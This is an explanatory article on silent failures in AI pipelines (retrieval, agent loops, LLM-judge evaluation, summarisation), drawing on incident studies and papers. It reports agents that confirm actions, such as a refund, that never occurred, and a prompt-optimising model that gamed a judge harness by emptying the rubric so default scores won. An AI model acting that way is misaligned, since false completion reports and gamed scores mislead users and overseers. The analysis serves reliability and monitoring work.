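# Silent failures shared by retrieval systems, agent loops, evaluation chains and summarisation pipelines in production AI

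## The four kinds of pipeline and what makes a failure silent

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. Companies usually run one as part of a pipeline, a chain of steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. Some steps call a language model and the rest run ordinary code. A pipeline can crash or return an error message, like any software, but it can also finish on time and return a well-written page that is wrong. A failure is silent if no error, alert or metric makes a person aware of it. The same few mechanisms cause silent failures in four common kinds of pipeline: retrieval systems, agent loops, evaluation chains and summarisation pipelines.

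An invented company serves as the example for all four kinds of pipeline. Its staff ask an assistant questions, and it searches the company's policy documents before answering. The assistant can also act on requests, such as filing an expense claim. Every night another model scores the day's conversations, and every Friday managers receive a one-page digest of what staff asked and how well the assistant performed. In March the company raised its daily meal allowance for travellers from €45 to €55, but nobody removed the old travel policy from the document store.

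### Retrieval

A retrieval system takes in a question and a collection of documents, and produces an answer based on a few passages from those documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) divides the work into two phases. In the first, before anyone asks a question, code cuts the documents into chunks, because most documents are too long to search whole. An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a database stores the lists. Code can then find similar texts by comparing their lists.

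The second phase begins when an employee asks what she may spend on meals in Lyon. The same embedding model turns her question into an embedding, and the database returns the k chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, with k set by the engineers. The language model then generates an answer from the question and those chunks.

A search of this kind returns the k closest chunks whether or not any of them answers the question, unless somebody has added a cut-off. The old allowance and the new one probably appear in almost identical sentences, so their embeddings will be similar too, and the distance between two embeddings does not show which policy is in force. A warning elsewhere in the document may not help, because conventional pipelines embed each chunk in isolation, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out. The word "superseded" on the title page therefore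 does not affect the embedding of a paragraph on page four.

Embeddings also have a limit that better training cannot remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long an embedding must be if every possible set of k documents, out of n, is to be the top result for some question. They required each set to beat all other documents by a score gap of at least 2γ, and proved that the number of dimensions d (the length of the list) must satisfy

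d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With a million documents, k = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 3,296 dimensions, while most embeddings in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000. Some sets of documents are then out of reach of every question at that margin, and the search still returns k chunks each time. The bound is no threat to a company with a thousand policy documents and k = 10, where it comes to 23. Real embedding models need more than the bound, though nobody can read off how much more for a given collection.

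### Agent loops

An agent loop takes a request, makes changes in other systems and returns a closing message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invented assistant works the same way. Code sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model generates either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a query to the expense system. The code runs any tool call, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model generates a message without a tool call.

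A model's context is the text it receives when it produces its next output. In an agent loop, the context grows with every pass and contains the model's earlier outputs along with the tool results. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It builds the context, runs the tools, parses the output and, in an evaluation, records the scores.

The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the task is finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that confirms a reservation change and a $686 refund when the database has no record of either. The invented assistant can fail in the same way, by reporting that the claim is filed when the expense system has no record of it.

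### Evaluation chains and summarisation pipelines

An evaluation chain turns the record of a run and a set of criteria into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what the agent generated and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. Ordinary code can check many outcomes, such as whether the expense system holds a claim. It is poorly suited to judging whether an explanation of the parental leave policy was accurate and clear, because many different wordings would be acceptable. Teams use an LLM judge for that, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human grader. In the invented company, the harness places each question, the retrieved chunks, the answer and a scoring guide in the judge's context. It then parses a score from the judge's reply and averages the night's scores into one point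 on a chart.

A faulty evaluation can still produce a score in the expected range. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. A researcher found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. The 42% score did not look odd in itself, and the error came to light because someone examined how the score was produced.

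A summarisation pipeline condenses text that its readers don't have time to read in full. To write the Friday digest, the harness has a model summarise each conversation, then each day's summaries, then the five daily results. Every pass after the first works from summaries alone. Agent loops often contain a small pipeline of this kind, because a model can take only a limited amount of context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has the model summarise its own message history near that limit and continues from the summary. The article warns that aggressive compression can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later, and by then the model is working without the original.

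### What ordinary monitoring measures

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers who run large services, recommends four measurements for teams that can track only four: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors (the rate of failed requests) and saturation (how full the system is). Most teams also track uptime, the share of time the service responds at all.

Suppose the employee going to Lyon gets an answer based on the old policy. The service replies in two seconds with HTTP status 200, the success code, and a sentence that gives the allowance as €45. Latency, error rate and uptime are normal, as they would be if the sentence gave the correct €55, because the two answers have the same form and differ by one digit. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, describes a similar case in which an intermediate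 server drops one of the user's messages before it reaches the model. The model generates an answer anyway, and the monitoring system records a success. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes silent failures in agents similarly, noting that an agent can leave its task incomplete with no exception, error code or rise in latency.

The problem is older than language models. Google counts a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and says only end-to-end tests can detect it. These tests need questions whose right answers are known in advance, which live traffic mostly lacks. Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth among the drawbacks of monitoring agents in production.

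### Gray failure and differential observability

In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) use the term "differential observability" for a gap between what a system's users experience and what its monitoring records. They studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their model has a system, an observer inside it that gathers information about its health, and "apps", which are the programs or people that use it. A gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

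In one group of Azure incidents, virtual machines had severe network problems, caused for instance by a faulty driver. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, regular signals that a machine is running, and these travelled by a local route that did not use the broken network. The detector went on recording healthy machines until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues sort the possibilities into four cases:

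| | App observes no problem | App observes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer records health** | No failure, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure |
| **Observer records a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, such as a crash |

The invented company's dashboard is an observer in this sense, and an employee whose claim never arrives corresponds to an app with a problem. But the definition must be broadened to cover the meal allowance. The customers in the Azure incidents could tell that their connections had failed, whereas the employee who reads "€45" has no reason to doubt it. Neither she nor the dashboard detects a problem, so her case falls in the top left cell of the table, under "no failure". Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, proposes the term "fail-plausible" for the version of this failure in which a system turns an internal error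 into coherent false text. Silent failure, as defined above, includes both the cases the user notices and those nobody notices.

Huang and colleagues observed that gray failures tend to get worse. A memory leak, for example, slows a machine and eventually stops it, at which point the observer detects the fault. An outdated allowance causes no such decline, so the assistant could go on quoting it for years.

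### Bajaj's detectability predicate

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, puts the condition in symbols. Let s be the state of the system and let 𝓜 = {M₁, …, Mₙ} be the set of measurements that its operators have deployed, such as error rate, latency and the judge's average score. For each measurement Mᵢ, let Dᵢ be the distribution of values it takes when the system is working. Then

δ(s, 𝓜) = 1 if Mᵢ(s) ∉ Dᵢ for at least one Mᵢ in 𝓜
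δ(s, 𝓜) = 0 otherwise

δ is 1 when at least one deployed measurement differs by more than some tolerance from the value it would take in a working system. A failure with δ = 0 is "evaluation-blind", and its expected time to detection is infinite as long as the set of measurements doesn't change. People discover the failure only if they add a measurement, read the outputs, or notice damage it has caused.

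Bajaj then asks whether any measurement could have helped. Let 𝓜* be the set of all measurements that someone could build from the system's available signals. Blindness is incidental if δ(s, 𝓜) = 0 but δ(s, 𝓜*) = 1, meaning that a suitable monitor was possible but nobody had installed it. It is structural if δ(s, 𝓜*) = 0, meaning that no function of the available signals separates the failing state from a working one. The stale allowance is incidental, since a few lines of code could compare each amount the assistant quotes with the current figure in the finance system. A misreading of an ambiguous clause would be structural if the people who drafted it never recorded what they meant, because somebody would have to ask them. Huang and colleagues had made a similar distinction between "extrinsic" gray failures, which a better observer would catch, and "intrinsic" ones, where each component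 has only a partial view of the system.

Whether blindness to a failure is structural or incidental depends on which signals one counts as available. A bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, corrupted the training computation while every training curve looked healthy. Bajaj classes the bug as structural, but a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Anyone who counts that specification as an available signal would call the blindness incidental.

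The predicate also does not capture whether the person who has to act learns of the failure. One component in the assistant that Wu operates could not find a file and ran in a reduced mode for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the message. If 𝓜 included log messages, δ would be 1 even though the failure was silent.

### Text from another step

Each of the four pipelines uses text that another step produced and has no independent way to check whether that text is correct. A retrieved chunk, a tool result, a transcript and a daily summary all arrive as context, and any of them can be well formed but false.

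*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested how such failures affect agent loops. The researchers asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, and introduced faults into the catalogue service, such as ignoring one condition. The service still returned a well-formed count with status 200. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs, and three frontier models did so in 70.2%. Because the researchers planted the faults, these figures measure how agents respond to bad data, not how often they encounter it.

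An LLM judge that could block suspicious results barely helped, leaving 70.8% of answers wrong. The harness then sent extra queries to test whether the service was ignoring a search condition. The number of records that meet the condition plus the number that don't must equal the total when the condition is removed, and if the service ignores the condition, the counts don't add up. When the judge was given the results of this check and could block answers, wrong answers fell to 6.1%. When the harness passed on the judge's verdict only as advice, 71.2% of answers were still wrong.

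The invented company has no such check. Its judge receives the outdated chunk with the answer, finds €45 in both and gives full marks. On Friday the digest lists travel expenses among the topics the assistant handles well.

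## What incident records show about silent failures

Incident records contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed. The invented company's meal allowance error would not appear in one, because its staff haven't noticed the error and its dashboard doesn't show it. Incident records are still the best evidence on how long silent failures last and who discovers them, but they are much weaker evidence on how common such failures are.

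### Eight weeks in one system

Wu operates a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends digests and answers to its owner through chat apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents met three conditions. The failure reached production, it went on for a time while every automated indicator was green, and Wu closed it with a full postmortem, a written reconstruction of its causes. Wu grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

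| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A macOS text tool stopped at a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A parser read a model's output by line position, so one missing line shifted every later field |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | A digest failed with "502: Bad Gateway", and the real cause, an exhausted quota, never reached the owner |
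| Error turned into false text | 4 | A model reported a "platform crisis" after error messages had entered its context |
| Skipped step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu reports that failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three alarms failed. In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved a "task complete" note under a filename reserved for control instructions. From then on, the model answered every message with a code that the gateway removes, so the owner received nothing.

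In the 60-day incident, macOS blocked both backups to an external drive and the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. For part of that time, somebody knew the backup was failing, so the failure was not silent throughout in the sense used here. Wu elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation, and it included weeks of testing and rejecting six explanations.

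A person reading the output noticed roughly 70% of the failures, with remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". The 70% is an estimate, since Wu describes the shares as qualitative and gives only words such as "high" and "rising" for some of the other detection channels. The system's 4,286 unit tests (small automated checks on pieces of code) caught almost none of these failures, but this is expected because a failure caught by a test would not have become a silent incident.

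### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu traced nearly every incident to three layers of cause. The trigger starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer keeps people from finding out. In one case, a bulk-editing tool added a line of code to eight jobs but left out an import that the line needed, so the line failed in all eight. Each job had a guard that let it continue when a check broke, so the jobs ran without their new validation and every test passed. The missing import was the trigger, the bulk edit was the amplifier and the guard was the concealer.

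Someone had fixed the same omission in a single place two days earlier. Wu reports that every recurrence in the record followed a repair that fixed only the trigger. New triggers, such as a malformed character or a missing line, will always appear, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its engineers control them. In the invented company, deleting the old travel policy would correct the meal allowance, but the document store would still keep outdated versions of other policies, and the nightly judge would still compare answers with the same outdated text.

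All of this comes from one system on one computer. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, the Anthropic model that had helped build the system, and no independent annotator checked their classifications. Claude also drafted the paper. Wu concedes that other observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents count as silent failures. The data exclude failures that were still undetected when the study ended, and some of these may have lasted longer than 60 days.

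### Who notices at larger providers

Wu's 70% could reflect an unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read the output. But large services with full-time engineers also depend on people to notice failures. According to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. A human report does not prove that a failure was silent, since an engineer may have found it in an error log. The monitoring was less varied than in other cloud services, though, with 25.9 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74.4.

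Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how long it can take to diagnose a fault after users complain. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer contexts, which gave worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. By then, two more bugs had appeared, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

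Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Wu's three layers fit the case well. The misrouting was the trigger, the load-balancing change was the amplifier, and the insensitive evaluations were the concealer.

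Much the same happened the following spring with Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarises the episode, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. It announced the change, and reversed it on 7 April after users objected.
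- On 26 March, it released code that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write less, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. A broader set of evaluations then revealed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

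Only the bug and the instruction were silent failures, because the lower default was a deliberate and public choice. Anthropic says that users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems. Providers choose which incidents to write about, so these accounts cannot show how often such incidents happen.

### Two collections of incidents

In two collections of incidents, about half of the failures were silent. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 150 incidents, 97 from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes and classed 51% as silent degradation, in which the outputs pass every health check but are wrong. Silent degradation took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.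 In the paper's opening example, a retrieval system ran for 11 days before anyone noticed that its answers had got worse.

The true share of silent failures in this collection is probably higher than 51%. Paul and Nandy put another 22% of the incidents in a separate category for outputs that are valid in form but wrong in meaning, and they say health checks cannot detect these either. Only 11% of incidents fall into more than one of the paper's cross-cutting categories, so at least 62% would count as silent under the definition used here.

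Paul and Nandy also conclude that such systems fail at the boundaries between components rather than within them. They attribute 38 incidents to retrieval, 31 to generation, 29 to tools, 28 to the code that coordinates the steps, and 24 to mismatched data formats or limits between components. But they included only incidents in systems with two or more AI components and coded each one by its "failing component boundary", which left little room for any other result. Wu likewise places the failures that go unnoticed longest in the "seams" between simple parts, but neither paper measures how many failures begin inside a single component.

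Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents, or 53%, as silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. The median time to detection ranged from 2 hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours for evaluation failures.

Several features of this dataset weaken the 53% figure. Five of the incidents are evaluation failures, which Bajaj defines as silent, and without them the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. One of the other public cases, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, was not an AI system. Bajaj also wrote 14 synthetic composites based on anonymised company failures. The 53% excludes them. Including them gives 52%, which Bajaj treats as a sign that the finding is robust, but cases composed by the author cannot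 support that conclusion.

Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. An outside annotator, Pandey, then reviewed a sample of 20 and agreed with the failure class Bajaj had chosen for each, but Bajaj reports no such check on which incidents were silent. Bajaj cites Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) as related work and discloses this link.

### Bug reports

The share of silent failures in bug reports depends on the software. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines GitHub reports from four projects and finds that silent errors are the most common symptom, with 108 cases. They make up 11% of the reports for LangChain (5 of 47) and 39% of those for CrewAI (14 of 36), although both are frameworks for building agents. Crashes account for 79% of the LangChain reports and 2% of those for Codex, the coding agent described earlier.

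The search method also affects which failures are found. *LogicHunter* (2026) presents a testing tool that found 40 previously unknown bugs in three agent frameworks, 32 of them silent. Other test generators, judged by their usual criteria, found none. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in inference engines, the programs that run language models on servers. Because the sample includes only silent errors, it can't be used to estimate what share of all errors are silent, but it does show that a pipeline's silent errors can come from the software it runs on. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a drop in accuracy.

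### Failures counted in test runs

Researchers who know the right answers in advance can find failures that no user would report. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles exchange messages. Of the failures it found, about 75% were silent: the system gave a wrong or underspecified answer and raised no exception. Another 16% were empty answers, which the study counted as explicit failures. In a harness that does not check for empty answers, these would also be silent, raising the silent share to about 91%.

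GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, judged whether the answers were correct. When Ma and colleagues gave the same failures to three other models, they often disagreed about the type of failure. For example, when one system replied that its tools could not answer the question, one judge labelled this an empty answer and another labelled it a wrong fact.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure differently, as a patch that passes the available functional checks but is insecure. The researchers gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable traces. Automated security checks flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170. In one of them, the agent had to repair code that passed outside input to a system shell. It added a length check and renamed some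 variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

The agents left out a necessary protection in 82 cases, added a new weakness in 52 and built an inadequate defence in 36. Dividing these 170 cases by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this is not a failure rate for coding agents, because Bai and colleagues chose the later tasks to fill gaps in their classification and reviewed only patches that the automated checks had flagged.

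Some of the frameworks include a reviewer agent, which rarely flagged the weakness in the confirmed cases. The study cannot show how often reviewers succeed, because those cases exclude any patch that a reviewer had successfully corrected. It does show that different frameworks can fail in the same way. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced patches with the same type of weakness, and these patches account for 107 of the 170 failures. The frameworks shared a model, tasks and prompts, any of which may explain this.

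### Pandey's seven failure modes

Pandey listed seven failures that standard metrics would miss, based on experience with large production systems. The last column names the metrics that, in Pandey's judgement, give at least a partial or late signal. AgentBench is a benchmark for agents, and MT-Bench is a benchmark for conversation.

| Failure mode | What happens | Partial signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading decision error | An early mistake, such as choosing the wrong customer record, makes the later steps consistent with one another but wrong | Accuracy, AgentBench |
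| Silent degradation of a tool | A tool returns stale or incomplete data in a valid format | None |
| Distribution collapse | Outputs narrow to a few patterns that score well | None |
| Inconsistency across entry points | The same request gets different decisions through an app and an API | MT-Bench |
| Explanation-decision decoupling | The decision is right, but the stated reason did not drive it | None |
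| Erosion under latency pressure | Under heavy load, the system skips steps to meet its time limit | Accuracy |
| Proxy goal convergence | A measured goal such as clicks improves while the real goal declines | None |

Pandey reports that detection took several days for a cascading error, one to two weeks for a distribution collapse and several weeks for a proxy goal, but gives no production data for any of these failures. The examples include recommendation and risk-scoring systems, so they are not specific to language models.

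The last column is also a judgement, not a measurement. Pandey ran experiments on four of the modes, but with simulated data. For distribution collapse, the simulation drew outputs from 20 categories, then 8, then 3, and was set up to hold accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88. A diversity score fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Bajaj nevertheless cites the flat accuracy as empirical data. The seven modes are a useful checklist, and the simulation shows that a diversity score can detect a collapse, but it can't show that accuracy stays flat in real systems.

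### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Source | Unit | Meaning of "silent" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Incidents in one assistant | Indicators green for a time | 22 of 22, by selection |
| Paul and Nandy | Incidents from projects and companies | Wrong output passes health checks | 51% |
| Bajaj | Public incidents | No alert, found by people | 53% |
| *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs* | Bug reports | Wrong result without a warning | 11% for LangChain, 39% for CrewAI |
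| Ma and colleagues | Failures in test runs | Wrong or vague answer without an exception | About 75% |
| Bai and colleagues | Code-repair traces | Insecure patch passes functional checks | 170 of 1,030 |

An average of these results would not describe any real population, because some are shares of incidents and others are shares of bug reports, failed runs or all runs. The studies also define "silent" in conflicting ways. An insecure patch that passes its tests would count as a success in a study that checks only whether the answer is right. Some failures may also be counted twice, because Paul and Nandy drew on LangChain and CrewAI, as did the study of bug reports.

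How cases were selected skews the figures in different directions. Incident collections leave out failures that nobody has found, which lowers the silent share. Court records over-represent failures that did serious harm, and tests with planted or chosen difficulties can produce almost any rate. The similarity of the 51% and 53% figures is therefore probably a coincidence.

None of these studies can show how many answers in a thousand are wrong without anyone noticing, which is what an engineer would most like to know. Anthropic's figures of 0.8% and 16% come closest, but they measure the reach of a single routing error, and Anthropic could calculate them only after finding the cause.

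## Default values that change results without an error

When a caller leaves out an optional setting, a function uses a default value. Error-handling code often does something similar when it cannot read a value, substituting another one and carrying on. Both are silent defaults if the code does not report what it did. The result has the normal form and falls in the normal range, so the next step in the pipeline accepts it. Silent defaults in retrieval affect which passages the language model receives, and those in evaluation code affect the scores that engineers use to decide whether the system works.

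### Three definitions of "closest"

A retrieval system looks for the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the question, and "closest" has more than one definition. Let q be the question's embedding and d a chunk's embedding. Each is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow from the origin, and |d| is the length of the arrow. Three measures are common:

- The inner product, q·d, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher value means a closer match.
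- Cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), divides the inner product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the arrows. A higher value means a closer match.
- Squared Euclidean distance, |q − d|², adds up the squared differences between the entries. A lower value means a closer match.

Multiplying out the squared distance shows how the three are related:

|q − d|² = |q|² + |d|² − 2 q·d

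If both vectors are normalised, meaning scaled to length 1, the inner product equals the cosine and the right-hand side becomes 2 − 2cos. The distance then falls as the cosine rises, so all three measures rank the chunks in the same order.

Without normalisation, the rankings can differ. Take the query (1, 0) and three chunks with two-number embeddings:

| Chunk | Cosine | Inner product | Squared distance | Squared distance after normalisation |
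|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | **0.95** | 3 | 5 | **0.10** |
| B (0.6, 0.6) | 0.71 | 0.6 | **0.52** | 0.59 |
| C (4, 4) | 0.71 | **4** | 25 | 0.59 |

Cosine ranks A first because it points in nearly the same direction as the query. Squared distance ranks B first because its arrow is short and ends near the query's. The inner product ranks C first because C is long, even though it points in exactly the same direction as B. A system that retrieves one chunk would therefore give the language model a different passage under each measure, and none of the searches would raise an error. Real embeddings usually vary less in length than these, so the differences in ranking tend to be smaller.

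Chroma, an open-source database for embeddings, uses squared Euclidean distance by default, according to its documentation, and offers cosine similarity and the inner product as alternatives. An engineer who expects cosine similarity but keeps the default gets the expected ranking only if the embeddings are normalised. The default may also differ if the collection is moved to another database.

Chroma's *Frequently Asked Questions and Commonly Encountered Issues* recommends normalising embeddings before adding them, and describes distances in the tens or hundreds as a typical symptom of unnormalised embeddings. Because a cosine is never below −1, the formula limits the squared distance between two normalised vectors to 4. A larger value proves that at least one vector is not normalised, although smaller values don't prove that both are.

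According to the same page, Chroma uses its own default embedding model if a program names none when it creates or opens a collection. If a different model produced the stored embeddings, the new ones often have a different number of entries, and Chroma raises an error that gives both numbers. But two models can produce embeddings of equal length whose entries have unrelated meanings. Chroma then raises no error, and the search returns chunks that have little to do with the question. Chroma now reduces this risk by saving the choice of model with the collection.

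Software can warn users when it applies a default. Some models produce a vector for each fragment of a text, and software must combine these into one embedding. When the sentence-transformers library loads a model that does not specify how to do this, it defaults to averaging the vectors and prints a warning. Averaging may be wrong for that model, but an engineer who reads the warning can check.

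### An index rebuild and an 11-day decline

Paul and Nandy's paper opens with an incident of this kind, in which a retrieval system's answers got worse for 11 days before anyone noticed. They report that a rebuild of the index, the data structure that the database searches, changed how the embeddings were normalised. Similarity scores shifted, and irrelevant documents reached the language model, which generated confident wrong answers. The system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, while every component continued to pass its health checks. F1 combines precision P (the share of returned items that are right) and recall R (the share of right items that the system returns) as 2PR / (P + R).

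A change in normalisation can reorder the chunks, as in the table above, if the database uses squared distance or the inner product. It can also break a cut-off without changing the order. Suppose the system accepts chunks whose inner product with the question is at least 0.6. When all vectors have length 1, the inner product equals the cosine. If new code stops normalising the questions and a question's embedding has length 2, every inner product for that question doubles. Chunks with a cosine of 0.3 now pass, and the model's context fills with weak matches.

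With squared distance, the same mistake has the opposite effect. When all vectors have length 1, a cut-off of 0.8 also corresponds to a cosine of 0.6. If the question vector has length 2 instead, the squared distance becomes 5 − 4cos, which is never below 1, so the system rejects every chunk. An empty result is easy to notice unless the code replaces it with something else.

Paul and Nandy attribute 16 of their 150 incidents (10.7%) to index drift or stale embeddings, which shows that the 11-day case was not an isolated incident.

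### Truncated texts and missed neighbours

Embedding models accept a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If a chunk exceeds the limit, some libraries embed the beginning and ignore the rest without raising an error. The database then holds a valid embedding of only part of the chunk. Suppose the invented company's meal allowance appears past the limit in a long chunk about booking trains. A question about meals may not retrieve that chunk, because the allowance had no effect on its embedding. An engineer who opens the stored text will find the allowance there and may look for the fault elsewhere.

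Truncation is harmless if it affects almost no inputs, and a team can check this with a few lines of code that count how many of its chunks exceed the limit. In *CiteBench*, a benchmark for generating the sentences in which scientific papers cite one another, Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) cut inputs to 4,096 tokens to save computation, although their model could take 16,384. They reported that only 0.007% of inputs in their datasets were longer than 4,096 tokens.

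Comparing a question with every stored embedding is slow, so many databases search approximately. Chroma's index links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question while keeping a list of candidates. The ef_search setting, which is 100 by default, determines the size of that list. A shorter list makes the search faster but more likely to miss a close match.

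Chroma illustrates the risk with a test on 50,000 embeddings. The query was one of the stored embeddings, so the best match was itself, at distance 0. With a candidate list of 10, the search missed it and returned other embeddings. With a list of 100 and a more carefully built index, the search found it but took 42% longer. The setting that failed was well below the default, but Chroma's documentation advises engineers to experiment because the right value depends on their data.

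The failed search still returned all k chunks, because the next-best candidates replaced the one it missed. A question that no document answers also gets k chunks, so the number of results is no evidence that the search worked.

### A tokenizer that deletes most of a Bulgarian text

Evaluation code often compares generated text with a reference written by a person. ROUGE, a family of metrics developed for summaries, does this by counting shared words. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. The code must first split each text into tokens, which for ROUGE are usually whole words.

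The default tokenizer in the Python package rouge_score converts text to lower case and keeps only Latin letters and digits. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) reports that, for emergency warnings in Bulgarian and Greek, the tokenizer keeps only about 2% of the tokens in the Bulgarian references and about 5% of those in the Greek ones. The tokens it keeps are digits and names in Latin script.

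Suppose a Bulgarian reference means "Leave the building and call 112", and a model generates a sentence that means "Stay in the building and call 112". The default tokenizer keeps only "112" from each, so the dangerous sentence gets a perfect score of 1. A correct translation that spelled out the number in Bulgarian words would get 0. The average of such scores over a hundred warnings would probably look unremarkable.

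Gonella and colleagues replaced the tokenizer with one that recognises letters in any script. They also computed BLEU, another metric based on shared words, with a package whose default tokenizer handles all five languages in their study. A default setting can therefore make one column of a results table invalid while the column beside it is sound.

Other settings change ROUGE scores less. Only some evaluations use stemming, which reduces words to a common stem so that "warned" matches "warning". Funkquist and colleagues used Hugging Face's ROUGE package without stemming. On one dataset, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the input scored 13.34 out of 100. The dataset's creators had reported 18.82 for a baseline of the same name.

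Funkquist and colleagues warn that the evaluation settings differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the 5.5-point gap comes from the ROUGE software. Still, the gap is larger than the 3.2 points between CiteBench's baseline and its best trained model on that dataset. A reader who compared the two papers' scores directly could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between methods. Gonella and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the version of every package they used.

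### A broken prompt that improved the score

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a default that rewarded a broken evaluation. An LLM judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the harness kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings, measured by mean absolute error (the average size of the difference between the two).

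In one rewrite, the second model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without criteria, the judge wrote loose prose that lacked the expected rating fields. The harness's parser found no ratings, so it substituted a 3 for each missing rating and reported no error. The mean absolute error improved from 0.96 to 0.92, and the harness selected the empty prompt as the winner.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose people rate five codebases, and a judge ranks them sensibly but is too generous:

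| | Ratings of the five codebases | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 2, 4, 3, 2 | |
| Judge | 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | (1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.4 |
| Parser's default | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6 |
| Judge minus 1 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | (0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.4 |

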